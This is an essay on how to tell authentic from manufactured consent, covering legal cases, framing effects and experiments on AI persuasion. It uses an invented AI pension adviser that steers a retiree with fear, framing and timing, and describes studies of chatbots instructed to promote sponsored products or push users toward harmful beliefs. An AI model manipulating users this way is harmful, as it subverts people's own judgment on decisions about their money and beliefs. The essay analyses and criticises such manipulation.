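# Tests for telling authentic from manufactured consent

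## Consent, its validity and what it means to manufacture it

Consent is a person's agreement to let someone else do something that would otherwise wrong them. Surgery, for example, would be a grave assault if the patient had not agreed to it. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote that consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2017) describes this as the exercise of a normative power, meaning that people who consent change what others may do to them.

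Saying "yes" does not always make an act permissible. Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that someone who hands a wallet to a threatening robber, even enthusiastically, gives the robber no right to it. Consent that does make an act permissible is called valid consent, and most of the theory of consent concerns what distinguishes it from invalid consent.

### Three conditions, and a case that meets them

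Medical ethics has worked longest on the problem of what makes consent valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, bioethicists count consent as valid when the person has enough capacity, information and freedom from pressure.

Capacity is the mental ability to make the decision at hand. The information condition is harder to define, because writers disagree about whether disclosing the facts is enough or the person must also understand them. There are three legal standards for how much to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what the particular patient would find relevant.

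At least three things may undermine voluntariness, the third condition. Coercion is roughly a threat to make people seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it clouds judgment, such as immediate cash for a kidney. A lack of decent alternatives may also undermine voluntariness, as when a poor patient can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Philosophers dispute this last case, since the same reasoning would void the consent of a rich patient who takes an unpleasant drug because the alternative is death.

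In an invented case, Ruth is 62, and her pension savings have to last the rest of her life. After an hour's conversation with an AI adviser one evening, she authorises it to move her savings between funds without asking her each time. She is sharp and kept a school's accounts for twenty years. The adviser has told her the charges, the risk of loss and her right to cancel, and she could repeat all of it back. Nobody has threatened her or offered her a prize, and she was free to leave the money where it was.

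So Ruth has capacity, information and freedom from pressure. But the adviser belongs to a firm that earns more if she agrees. Early in the hour she said she dreads becoming a burden on her daughter, and the adviser brought this up whenever she hesitated. It described leaving the money alone as "falling behind". It raised the authorisation in the fiftieth minute, when she was tired and had already agreed to several smaller things. Even though everything the adviser said was true, it is reasonable to wonder whether the decision was Ruth's own.

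The three conditions don't settle every case. Bioethicists treat lies and deliberate deceit as clear violations of the information requirement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists mild manipulation as an open question. Its example is a doctor who begins and ends a prognosis with the hopeful news to make the whole feel more hopeful, and Ruth's adviser did something similar for an hour.

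The breadth of what Ruth signed raises the stakes, but it doesn't explain the doubt about her consent, which would remain if she had authorised a single large transfer. Bioethicists usually object to blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best and prefer consent to specific acts. But they object less to a waiver the patient can revoke at any time, and Ruth can revoke hers.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has already addressed firms that develop or deploy such agents, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

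### From Lippmann's public to a single person

The phrase "manufacture of consent" comes from the American journalist Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922), where he used it to describe how leaders manage what their followers know. In one of his examples, which involves no falsehood, the authorities in England, America and Germany during the First World War spread out publication of the losses from each big battle over long periods so that nobody formed an impression of the total. He also observed that wise leaders consult their subordinates partly "to make them feel that they have freely willed the result". He thought the creation of consent was a very old art that had improved because it now rested on psychological research instead of rule of thumb. He did not simply denounce it, and wrote that in dangerous times leaders usually have to secure unity "without real consent".

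Edward Bernays, often called the father of public relations, put the idea into practice professionally. In *Propaganda* (1928) he called the intelligent manipulation of mass habits and opinions an important element in democratic society, and he later titled another work *The Engineering of Consent* (1947). Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky used Lippmann's phrase as an accusation in the title of their book on the mass media, *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), as the site Bidoonism notes in its review of Lippmann. In *Deterring Democracy* (1991), Chomsky quotes Lippmann as saying that the manufacture of consent had become "a self-conscious art", but Lippmann's sentence was about persuasion. The change is small and may be fair to the passage as a whole, but it conflates persuasion with manufacturing consent, and anyone judging Ruth's case has to distinguish the two.

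All four men were writing about publics, and a public, as Lippmann himself insisted, is not an organism that thinks. Ruth does think, so in her case there is a judgment for an adviser to engage or to get around. Applied to one person, manufactured consent is agreement that the party seeking it has produced in a way that stops it from expressing the person's own judgment, even without threats or plain lies. Authentic consent is agreement that does express the person's own values and judgment. (Preferences that an unjust society has shaped, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses in the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, raise a neighbouring worry, but there the pressure need not come from whoever is asking.)

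Researchers who study AI persuasion make a similar distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and so undermines people's ability to deliberate and authorise decisions. In rational persuasion, people change their minds only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes much the same distinction but notes that researchers disagree about how to apply it.

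Manipulation and manufactured consent overlap but are not the same. Manipulation is something an influencer does, and under the DeepMind definition it must be deliberate. A firm that tuned its adviser to increase sign-ups might distort Ruth's decision without anyone intending it. Most tests for manufactured consent therefore start with her agreement and examine what would have changed it.

The question is urgent now because AI systems have become better at persuasion than professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them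 whether their partner was human. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had prepared in advance and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after coaching on the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6. The effects faded over time. Among people who answered again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months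 after the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

These experiments measured how far people moved, not whether the movement expressed their own judgment, and some participants may have learned something and sensibly changed their minds. But the AI's advantage probably came from the volume of its claims, which is a problem for the information condition. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasive effect, and a persuader's share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. An hour dense with facts would look like excellent disclosure to anyone checking whether Ruth was informed, but that density may be what moved her.

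The fading also matters because a signed authorisation stays in force until someone cancels it, even if the attitude behind it drifts back. Nobody has shown that decisions about pensions behave like opinions on policy or gifts of under a pound. If they do, much of the persuasion's effect on Ruth could fade within a year while the adviser kept moving her money.

### The last word and one's own commitments

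Enoch argues that consent matters because autonomy does, so Ruth may have lost some autonomy if the adviser manufactured her agreement. He also argues that the word "autonomy" covers two different values. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation is having the matter settled by one's own values or deep commitments.

He illustrates sovereignty with a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass the salt even after he insists. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but she has still overridden him on something that was his to decide.

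Enoch illustrates non-alienation with two patients who refuse a blood transfusion that would save their lives. The first is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. The second is a Christian Scientist whose faith rules out the treatment, and she stands by her refusal and wants to go on doing so. Their desires to avoid the transfusion may be equally strong. If both are unconscious, neither is deciding anything, so sovereignty matters less. Enoch sees no serious problem with treating the man, since he would gladly have been rid of his fear. But he still considers treating the Christian Scientist "an assault on her very self", because her refusal was part of who she is.

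The two values usually go together, but in Ruth's case they can separate. Nobody overruled her, so she seems to have kept the last word, but she used it to give up the last word on every later transfer. Whether the arrangement fits her commitments depends on what they are. If she has lived by the rule that she never puts money where she can't keep an eye on it, the arrangement conflicts with a deep commitment. If she has always hated dealing with money and longed to hand it to someone competent, the arrangement suits her, even though she agreed to it in the same hour and under the same pressure.

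The second Ruth is the harder case because her agreement matches her values, but the adviser may still have got it by working around her judgment. An outcome that fits the person is therefore some reason to think the consent is authentic, but it isn't proof.

Sovereignty also limits what any test could justify. Enoch argues that what a person would have agreed to can sometimes satisfy non-alienation but never sovereignty. So if Ruth had refused, a finding that she would have agreed under better conditions would not entitle the adviser to move her money.

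### Definition or evidence

Someone who says "Ruth's consent is authentic if she would have agreed without the pressure" may be defining authentic consent, or may only be describing evidence of it, a sign that usually accompanies authentic consent but may mislead. Enoch illustrates the evidential use with the question "What would Jesus do?" A believer can use the answer as a guide without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it.

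Counterexamples do more damage to a test meant to define authentic consent than to one meant only to provide evidence of it. One clear case of manufactured consent that passes the test refutes a definition but only makes an evidential test less reliable, just as a blood test can still be useful after missing an infection. However, anyone who uses the test as evidence needs some independent grasp of authentic consent, and there is no agreed measure of it to check the results against.

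On the evidential reading, a test can be wrong in two ways. It gives a false pass when it classes manufactured consent as authentic. Ruth's adviser, for example, might have manufactured her consent so effectively that she would cheerfully agree again after learning how it did so. It gives a false fail when it classes authentic consent as manufactured. Ruth might have meant for years to delegate and still back out if someone frightened her with a story about a market crash. A false pass leaves her exposed to whoever produced the agreement, while a false fail, if anyone acts on it, takes away a decision that was hers to make.

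Philosophers and researchers have proposed several tests. Most are counterfactual, meaning the result depends on whether the person would have agreed if some condition had been different.

- Ruth would have agreed even if the adviser had never worked on her fear of being a burden.
- She would have agreed even if she had known, during the hour, what the adviser was doing and why.
- She would have given the same answer under every equivalent frame, that is, every description of the choice that conveys the same facts about the options (a robustness test, since it requires one answer across a whole range of conditions).
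- She would agree after careful and informed thought, which makes this a reflection test.
- She would still agree after hearing a rival adviser argue for leaving the money alone or warn her about the first adviser.
- She will approve of the arrangement when she looks back on it later.

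## Agreement without the influence, and agreement knowing of it

An obvious way to test whether an influence produced a decision is to ask whether the person would have made the same decision but for that influence. If Ruth would have signed without the adviser's talk about her daughter, that talk seems to have made no difference. Lawyers call this a but-for test, and courts have applied it to consent for more than fifty years.

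### What would the patient have done?

The question comes up when a patient sues over harm from a risk the doctor didn't mention. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told his nineteen-year-old patient that about one in a hundred such operations ends in paralysis. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that a patient who would have gone ahead even after hearing of the risk "obviously has no complaint", because in that case the doctor's silence did not cause the injury.

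The judges then had to decide whose hypothetical answer counts. They asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided knowing the facts, and treated the patient's own testimony as one piece of evidence about that. By the time of the trial, the patient has suffered the injury and wants compensation for it, so they thought his own answer would be little more than a guess, coloured by hindsight.

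The prudent-patient standard makes a trial easier to run, but it is a poor guide to whether a decision was a person's own. The same judges accepted that patients may choose for any reason that appeals to them. Suppose a surgeon hides from Enoch's Christian Scientist that an operation involves a transfusion. Most prudent people would have agreed to the transfusion, so under this standard the surgeon's silence made no difference. A court could avoid that result by counting her faith as part of her "position", but it would then be asking what she herself would have decided.

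British courts ask what the actual patient would have chosen, and the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) shows how much the answer can depend on what the court imagines she was told. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders will stick during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, the shoulders stuck, and the lack of oxygen left her son with cerebral palsy. The trial judge asked what she would have done if told of the very small risk of grave injury to the baby, and found that she would not have chosen a caesarean. The Supreme Court thought he should have asked what she would have done if the doctor had told her about the 9–10% risk of stuck shoulders, which are an emergency for the mother as well, and discussed it without pressing her to accept a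 recommendation. The judges concluded that she would then probably have chosen the caesarean.

Taking an influence away isn't enough to define the test, because the test must also specify what replaces it. The judges chose a calm and honest discussion. In Ruth's case, the replacement could be a leaflet, a human adviser on a flat fee or an evening of television, and she might well decide differently after each.

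In *Montgomery*, the trial judge had doubted Montgomery's own account because of hindsight, the same worry that troubled the American judges. The obstetrician's testimony settled the matter. She had kept quiet because she believed that diabetic women who heard about the risk would ask for caesareans, and she said that Montgomery "would have no doubt" done so too. The best evidence of what the patient would have chosen therefore came from the person who had steered her away from it. A firm that sells through an AI adviser may hold similar evidence. If it tried the adviser with and without the talk about daughters and kept the version that signed up more people, its own records can be used to answer the but-for question, at least for its customers as a group.

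Some people can't say what they would have done, as in the House of Lords case *Chester v. Afshar* (2004). Carole Chester, who had had back pain for years, asked a surgeon about the risks of an operation. He replied that he hadn't crippled anybody yet, and didn't mention a 1–2% chance of serious nerve damage. He operated carefully three days later, but the operation left her partly paralysed. The trial judge found that with a proper warning she would not have had surgery that day and would have sought a second or third opinion. But she never claimed that she would have refused for good, which the judge took as a sign of her honesty.

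The judges split three to two. Lord Hoffmann, dissenting, thought her argument was about as logical as a gambler's complaint that, had he known the odds on number 7, he would have come back next week or gone to another casino. The risk would have been the same. Lord Hope accepted that ordinary principles of causation were against her but found for her anyway, because otherwise the duty to warn would be useless to the patients who need it most, those who would find the decision hard. Judge Peter Hughes later said in *Crossman v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* that the majority had altered the usual rule on causation to protect the patient's right to choose.

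The judges disagreed partly about what exactly Chester had agreed to. Lord Hope said that she "easily" satisfied the but-for test, meaning that she would not have had that operation on that day. Lord Bingham said that she failed it, because she had not shown that she would have avoided the surgery altogether. Ruth's case has the same ambiguity. Without the pressure she might have slept on it, phoned her daughter and signed a week later. If so, the adviser did not change whether she delegated, but did get her to do it that evening, without the phone call. Pressure to decide quickly often works this way, so a test based only on what the person would eventually have decided will miss much of it.

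The European Union has put the but-for question into its law on AI. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they "would not have otherwise taken". The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The wording closely follows the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which usually judges the matter by the average consumer, a standard similar to the prudent patient. The but-for question is only one of the AI Act's conditions, so changing somebody's mind is not an offence by itself. If Ruth lived in Dublin, her lawyers would also have to show that the adviser's techniques were purposefully manipulative, which might be difficult if the firm had simply kept whichever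 version sold best.

### Deal-breakers

The philosopher Tom Dougherty asks a but-for question about facts instead of influences. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), he argues that consent fails when the person is mistaken about a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made them refuse if they had known it. He reasons that people who consent mean to allow some things and not others, and that when there is a deal-breaker, what happens is not something they meant to allow.

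Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, discusses at length Dougherty's example of a pair of antique skis. Candace asks Courtney to store them. Courtney won't store anything that once belonged to a dictator, and the skis were Stalin's. In one version, only Candace knows this, and she keeps quiet. In another, neither of them knows, and Candace has done nothing wrong. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both, and Dougherty thinks that whether she has consented depends on her, not on Candace's innocence, so if her consent fails in the first version, it also fails in the second.

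The innocent version separates invalid consent from manufactured consent, since Courtney's agreement may be invalid there but Candace didn't engineer it. Taylor similarly argues that ignorance can undermine a person's consent without undermining their autonomy, because someone acting on a false belief may still be directing their own actions. He treats deception differently. In his example, a doctor knows that a patient will refuse any drug with sexual side effects, and lies to him so that he takes one. On Taylor's view, this undermines the patient's autonomy because the doctor has arranged the patient's beliefs to get the decision she wanted, so the decision is really hers. That is close to manufacturing consent, though Ruth's adviser did something similar with true statements.

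Ruth's adviser fails Dougherty's deal-breaker test only if Ruth didn't know some fact that would have made her refuse. One such fact might be that the firm earned more when she agreed. If she would have ended the conversation on learning this, she was missing a deal-breaker. If she already assumed it and didn't mind, the adviser passes the test, but the worry about the fiftieth minute remains.

Most Americans don't seem to use the deal-breaker test. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Roseanna Sommers gave online participants short stories in which one person lies about something they know is a deal-breaker for another, who agrees because of the lie. Marvin, for instance, would refuse elective ankle surgery if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor falsely tells him that his insurance will cover it, and he agrees. Participants rated whether he had consented on a scale from 0 ("not at all")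 to 100 ("very much"). Most philosophers of consent would presumably rate his consent near 0. The 97 answers averaged 66.6, and the most common answer was 100.

Other lies got similar results. The average was 77 for a woman who refused to sleep with married men and whose date lied about being married, 73 for buyers whose seller lied about termites and 82 for a man who let the police in because they lied about what they were looking for. Even when a man lied about having HIV and infected his partner, the average was 49. Participants still disapproved of the liars, giving the married man 85 out of 100 for wrongness and 13 for likeability. Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample, and most people again saw consent. In further experiments, participants treated coercion quite differently from deception, which suggests that they weren't just using "consent" to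 mean saying yes.

Participants read that the person in each story would have refused if they had known the truth, but still called the agreement consent. This doesn't refute Dougherty, since most people could be wrong about what makes consent valid, but it is a reason not to check his test by asking people whether they consented. Sommers suggests that victims of deception may not complain because they believe they gave away their rights by agreeing. If someone who has been lied to thinks that way, Ruth, who heard no lies, is even less likely to object.

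### Good arguments and other routes

People wrongly fail the but-for test whenever a good argument changes their minds. Suppose Ruth's daughter had shown her that Ruth's old funds charged twice as much as similar ones, and Ruth had moved her money for that reason. She would have left it where it was without those figures, so she fails the test, even though it is hard to think of a decision that better expresses her own judgment.

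The natural repair is to remove only the illegitimate influences and leave the good reasons in place. The AI Act does roughly this by naming the kinds of technique it covers. But someone then has to sort the adviser's remarks into reasons and pressure before applying the test, and people wanted the test partly because that sorting is hard. The reminder that Ruth doesn't want to burden her daughter could be either. It is true and bears on how she should manage her pension, but the adviser brought it up whenever she hesitated. Once people agree that a remark was pressure, the repaired test can still establish whether it mattered, but it can't establish that the remark was pressure in the first place.

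False passes occur when someone would have agreed anyway for another reason. Suppose the victim of Enoch's robber gives money to anyone who asks politely. He would have handed it over without the threat, but the robber still has no right to it, because the victim actually agreed under threat.

The other route may itself be manipulative. Perhaps the adviser's talk about Ruth's daughter and its talk of "falling behind" would each have been enough to make her sign. If either were removed, she would still have signed because of the other, so she passes a but-for test for each, even though together they produced her agreement. Removing both at once solves that problem, but only for someone with a complete list of the influences on her, and perhaps of what a competitor's adviser would have told her the next morning.

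The House of Lords faced a version of this problem in Chester's case. Lord Steyn held that she had not given informed consent "in the full legal sense", whatever she might have agreed to later. Even Lord Hoffmann, who would have rejected her claim, could see a case for a modest payment for the affront of not being allowed to choose. Negligence law mostly compensates injuries, so courts have a reason to ask whether the outcome would have been the same anyway. But when the question is whether consent was authentic, a patient who would have gone ahead anyway may still have lost the chance to make an informed choice.

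### Would she still agree if she knew?

Another test, which can be called a disclosure test, leaves the influence in place and checks whether the person would still agree if they knew how their agreement had come about. It handles the daughter's figures well, because learning that a fair comparison of charges changed her mind gives Ruth no reason to change it back. It also considers how she actually came to agree rather than how she might have.

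The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test of this kind for beliefs in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He had in mind societies in which the less powerful accept that the powerful deserve their position. His "critical theory test" is whether the less powerful would give up that belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. In an essay published after his death, he added that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. Ruth's adviser isn't coercive, but its authority over her savings also rests on an agreement that it brought about itself.

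The philosopher John Christman applies a similar idea to desires. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) he argued that a desire is a person's own only if they didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. In later work he asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected on its history. Alienation here means something stronger than mild disapproval, closer to disowning the desire and wanting to be rid of it, as Enoch's patient wanted to be rid of his fear of needles.

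Williams's version and Christman's can give different results for Ruth. She might be furious about the hour and still think handing over her money is a good idea. She wouldn't give up the decision, so she passes a test modelled on Williams's. Whether she passes Christman's depends on whether she is angry only at the adviser's conduct or also at her own wish to delegate. Neither result settles whether the adviser wronged her, since people can stand by a decision and rightly resent how somebody got them to make it.

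The disclosure test is hardest to apply to people whose influencer has also shaped how they react to the disclosure. If the adviser had spent months teaching Ruth that only nervous people question it, she might learn everything it had done and still approve. Christman saw this problem and requires that the reflection itself be free of distorting factors, such as manipulation. The requirement seems right, but it means someone has to know whether Ruth's reflection is manipulated before using it to find out whether her agreement was.

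### Experiments that reveal the influence

Manufactured agreement often persists after people learn how it was produced, which makes the disclosure test less useful. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form's default answer favoured prolonging life for some people and comfort for others. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand and others afterwards, with a chance to revise. The default still influenced choices.

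Loewenstein and colleagues found this reassuring because it suggests that defaults don't depend on deceit, but it is a problem for the disclosure test. If the default still makes a difference after disclosure, then some people who would stand by a directive to prolong life would have stood just as firmly by one for comfort if the form had made that the default. They would pass the test with either answer. They may have had no settled view and been happy to let the form decide, which isn't manipulation in any ordinary sense. But then passing the test shows only that they didn't mind the influence, and leaves open whether the answer came from their own values.

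Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested disclosure with chatbots that were trying to sell something. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that put them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. With a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%, and fewer than a quarter of participants in that group reported noticing any bias.

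From these figures we can answer the but-for question for the group, which no court can do for a single patient. Persuasion raised the share of people who picked a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, so at least 34 of every 61 people who picked one would not have done so without it. Nobody can tell which ones, and each of the 61 could sincerely say they liked the look of the book.

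Another group talked to the same kind of persuading chatbot, but was first warned explicitly that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, and the difference from 61.2% was small enough to be due to chance. This kind of disclosure, which is what shoppers usually get, had very little effect.

The researchers also let everyone swap their book for a dollar, then revealed what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and offered the same swap again. In the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices even after learning how the chatbot had influenced them. That is partly fair, but the swap was an easy version of the disclosure test. Only about a third of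 people had kept their book at the first offer, so a five-point drop means roughly one in seven of them gave it up after the disclosure. Nobody could choose again from the catalogue, so someone who now wished they had picked another book but still preferred theirs to a dollar counted as standing by the choice.

The five-point fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels. The full explanation changed some of their minds even though the labels had already told them which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label tells people a product is sponsored without helping them see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Even people in the labelled group did poorly when asked which products the chatbot had favoured.

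More detailed disclosure can reduce influence much more. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI model that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, such as that they should take high risks with their money. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the model's third reply, the others saw a notice that the model might be manipulative, and from then on the interface tagged any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be affecting the reader and described the model's hidden aim. People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points towards the model's aim on a 100-point scale. Those with the disclosures moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

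The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that labels fail and explanations work. One measured the choice of a novel and the other measured beliefs, and a sponsored novel is harmless while the hidden aims in the second experiment were not. Still, the results fit the word "properly" in Williams's test. Someone who can see which sentence is playing on which fear is much closer to understanding how they came to agree than someone who knows only that the adviser earns commission. If Ruth stood by her signature after reading a line about commission in the terms and conditions, that would be weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if she stood by it after going through the hour's transcript with the pressure marked.

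The disclosures lowered people's trust in the model's intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice. They made no difference to confidence, which rose by about 11 points in both groups. Ruth could therefore come to distrust the adviser and still leave the authorisation in force.

The test can also produce false fails, because telling people that they have been manipulated is itself an influence. Salvi and colleagues interpret the five-point fall partly as reactance, the urge to resist perceived pressure. Even if the arrangement suited Ruth, she might tear it up out of anger at how the adviser got her signature. Smith and colleagues gave their model only harmful aims, so resisting it was always the right response. We can't tell from their experiment whether the same tags would have put people off good advice that came with a little flattery.

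A further difficulty in running the test on a real adviser is finding a source for the explanation. Smith and colleagues instructed their model to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. At present, the firm that runs an adviser probably has the most reliable account of what the adviser did to produce someone's agreement.

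## The same answer under every equivalent description

Another way to test a decision is to describe the same facts in different words and see whether the answer changes. This robustness test doesn't require knowing what the adviser did. Suppose a patient accepts surgery when her doctor says that 90% of patients survive it, but would refuse if he said that 10% die. The two statements convey the same fact, so only the wording explains the difference. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and a patient who is subject to one fails the test.

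Ruth's adviser could have said that it would take every transfer off her hands, or that it would move her money without asking her. If she would have signed after hearing the first description but refused after hearing the second, her decision to sign seems to depend more on the adviser's wording than on what she thinks about her pension.

### How much depends on the wording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three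 chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. People tend to play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses, and the wording determined whether the students saw the outcomes as gains or losses.

Barbara McNeil and her colleagues tested the effect on a medical choice in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. In the survival frame, 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. The mortality frame presented the same outcomes as numbers of deaths.

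In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% chose radiation in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame. Their explanation is that radiation's early advantage looks bigger as a fall from ten deaths to none than as a rise from 90 survivors to 100. Experienced physicians and business students with statistical training were no less susceptible than patients, so Ruth's twenty years of school accounts may not protect her either.

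The people in these two experiments were answering questionnaires about an illness they didn't have, but researchers have replicated such studies dozens of times across many kinds of choice, according to Luke Gelinas's *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* (2015). Gelinas calls framing effects perhaps the best-established finding in the psychology of biased judgment.

Tversky and Kahneman think such reversals violate a basic rule of rational choice, which they call invariance. If a person would recognise on reflection that two descriptions are of the same problem, both should lead to the same choice, even if the person never reflects. Most of us would accept that rule for our own decisions, but it is much less obvious what follows for consent when somebody breaks it.

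### Does a reversible yes count?

The philosopher Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that consent doesn't count if it depends on how the choice is described. Samuel Director quotes and criticises his argument in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*.

1. The patient agrees to surgery with a 90% survival rate, which suggests that she has waived her right not to be operated on.
2. She would refuse the same surgery if the doctor gave the 10% mortality rate, which suggests that she has kept the right.
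3. The two descriptions are equally informative, and both are relevant to her decision.
4. The fact that the doctor happened to use one of them is no reason to privilege it, since whether an act is permissible can hardly depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked".
5. Her consent therefore doesn't settle whether the surgeon may operate.

Hanna also suggests, more tentatively, that if framing effects deprive consent of its force, consent may never have had much force of its own, because these effects are common and hard to avoid.

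Shlomo Cohen, who thinks doctors may use frames to steer patients towards treatment that is good for them, would reject the second step because the patient actually said yes and her refusal is only hypothetical. He also suggests, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and that giving an accurate survival rate involves neither. In *Consent's Been Framed* (2015), Eric Chwang gives replies to both points that seem right. He argues that the first would equally excuse a doctor who hid a serious risk, because that patient also said yes and her refusal is hypothetical too. On the second, he points out that someone can take advantage of a drunk person's agreeable mood without threatening or deceiving them, and the consent is still worthless.

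Gelinas questions whether a patient's hypothetical refusal undermines her actual consent. Hanna holds that if a patient would refuse on hearing a fuller description, this matters because it shows that she didn't know enough. But equivalent frames contain the same facts, so refusing under one doesn't show that she lacked information under the other. Gelinas concludes that a tendency to reverse one's choice does not by itself invalidate consent. He adds that patients may not understand both frames equally well. If talk of death reliably made patients misunderstand the odds, the mortality frame alone might not describe the surgery adequately, and step 3 would fail. Whether it does would have to be established for each pair of frames.

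Director accepts that the wording shouldn't affect the patient's decision, but denies that her consent is invalid when it does. People often agree to things for trivial reasons. In one of Director's examples, a waiter refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have picked the steak special if he had mentioned that instead. The refusal is absurd, but the example doesn't quite match the patient's case, because mentioning the steak would give the customer new information about the menu, whereas "10% die" adds nothing to "90% survive".

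Director also argues that competent adults have a right to be irrational, and that Hanna's view would let doctors treat them without regard to what they say. This is a serious objection to Hanna, who thinks the patient's consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may proceed. It has less force against someone who merely calls the consent invalid, because a patient who hasn't validly consented keeps her right not to be operated on.

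Chwang takes a position between Hanna's and Cohen's. He thinks consent to buy a bicycle is valid even if the buyer would not have bought it if told that 10% of riders were dissatisfied instead of that 90% were satisfied. In his view, medicine has stricter standards because more is at stake and doctors know far more than patients. He argues that these reasons for requiring doctors to inform patients are equally good reasons for dealing with framing effects. Director answers that buying a house also involves high stakes and an expert on the other side, yet nobody thinks an estate agent's choice of frame voids the sale.

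Ruth's pension also has both features, but the software that talked to her presents itself as an adviser. Chwang mentions a proposal by Steven Joffe and Robert Truog that the duty to inform comes from the professional's role as an adviser. If that is right, Ruth's position is more like the patient's than the house buyer's.

Most of this dispute is about validity, and consent could be valid without being authentic. Even if Director is right that the surgeon may operate, a patient's agreement is poor evidence of what they value if they would have refused when the same facts were worded differently. The robustness test can therefore help assess authenticity even if it doesn't show which rights someone has waived.

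### Would she agree if she were immune?

Chwang distinguishes two similar-sounding hypothetical questions: whether the patient would agree if she were immune to framing effects, and whether she would agree under any alternative frame.

A patient might say yes to "90% survive" and no to "10% die", even if a perfectly consistent version of her would say yes to both. Her real answer would still depend on the wording. Chwang objects that nobody can find out what the consistent version of her would say. Even if somebody could, he thinks doctors normally need consent the patient has actually given, free of this dependence on wording, and not an assurance that she would have given it.

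The any-frame question is about the patient as she is. She passes only if she said yes and would also have said yes to the other wordings, which means, by definition, that she is not subject to the framing effect. A doctor can at least gather evidence about this by asking in different ways.

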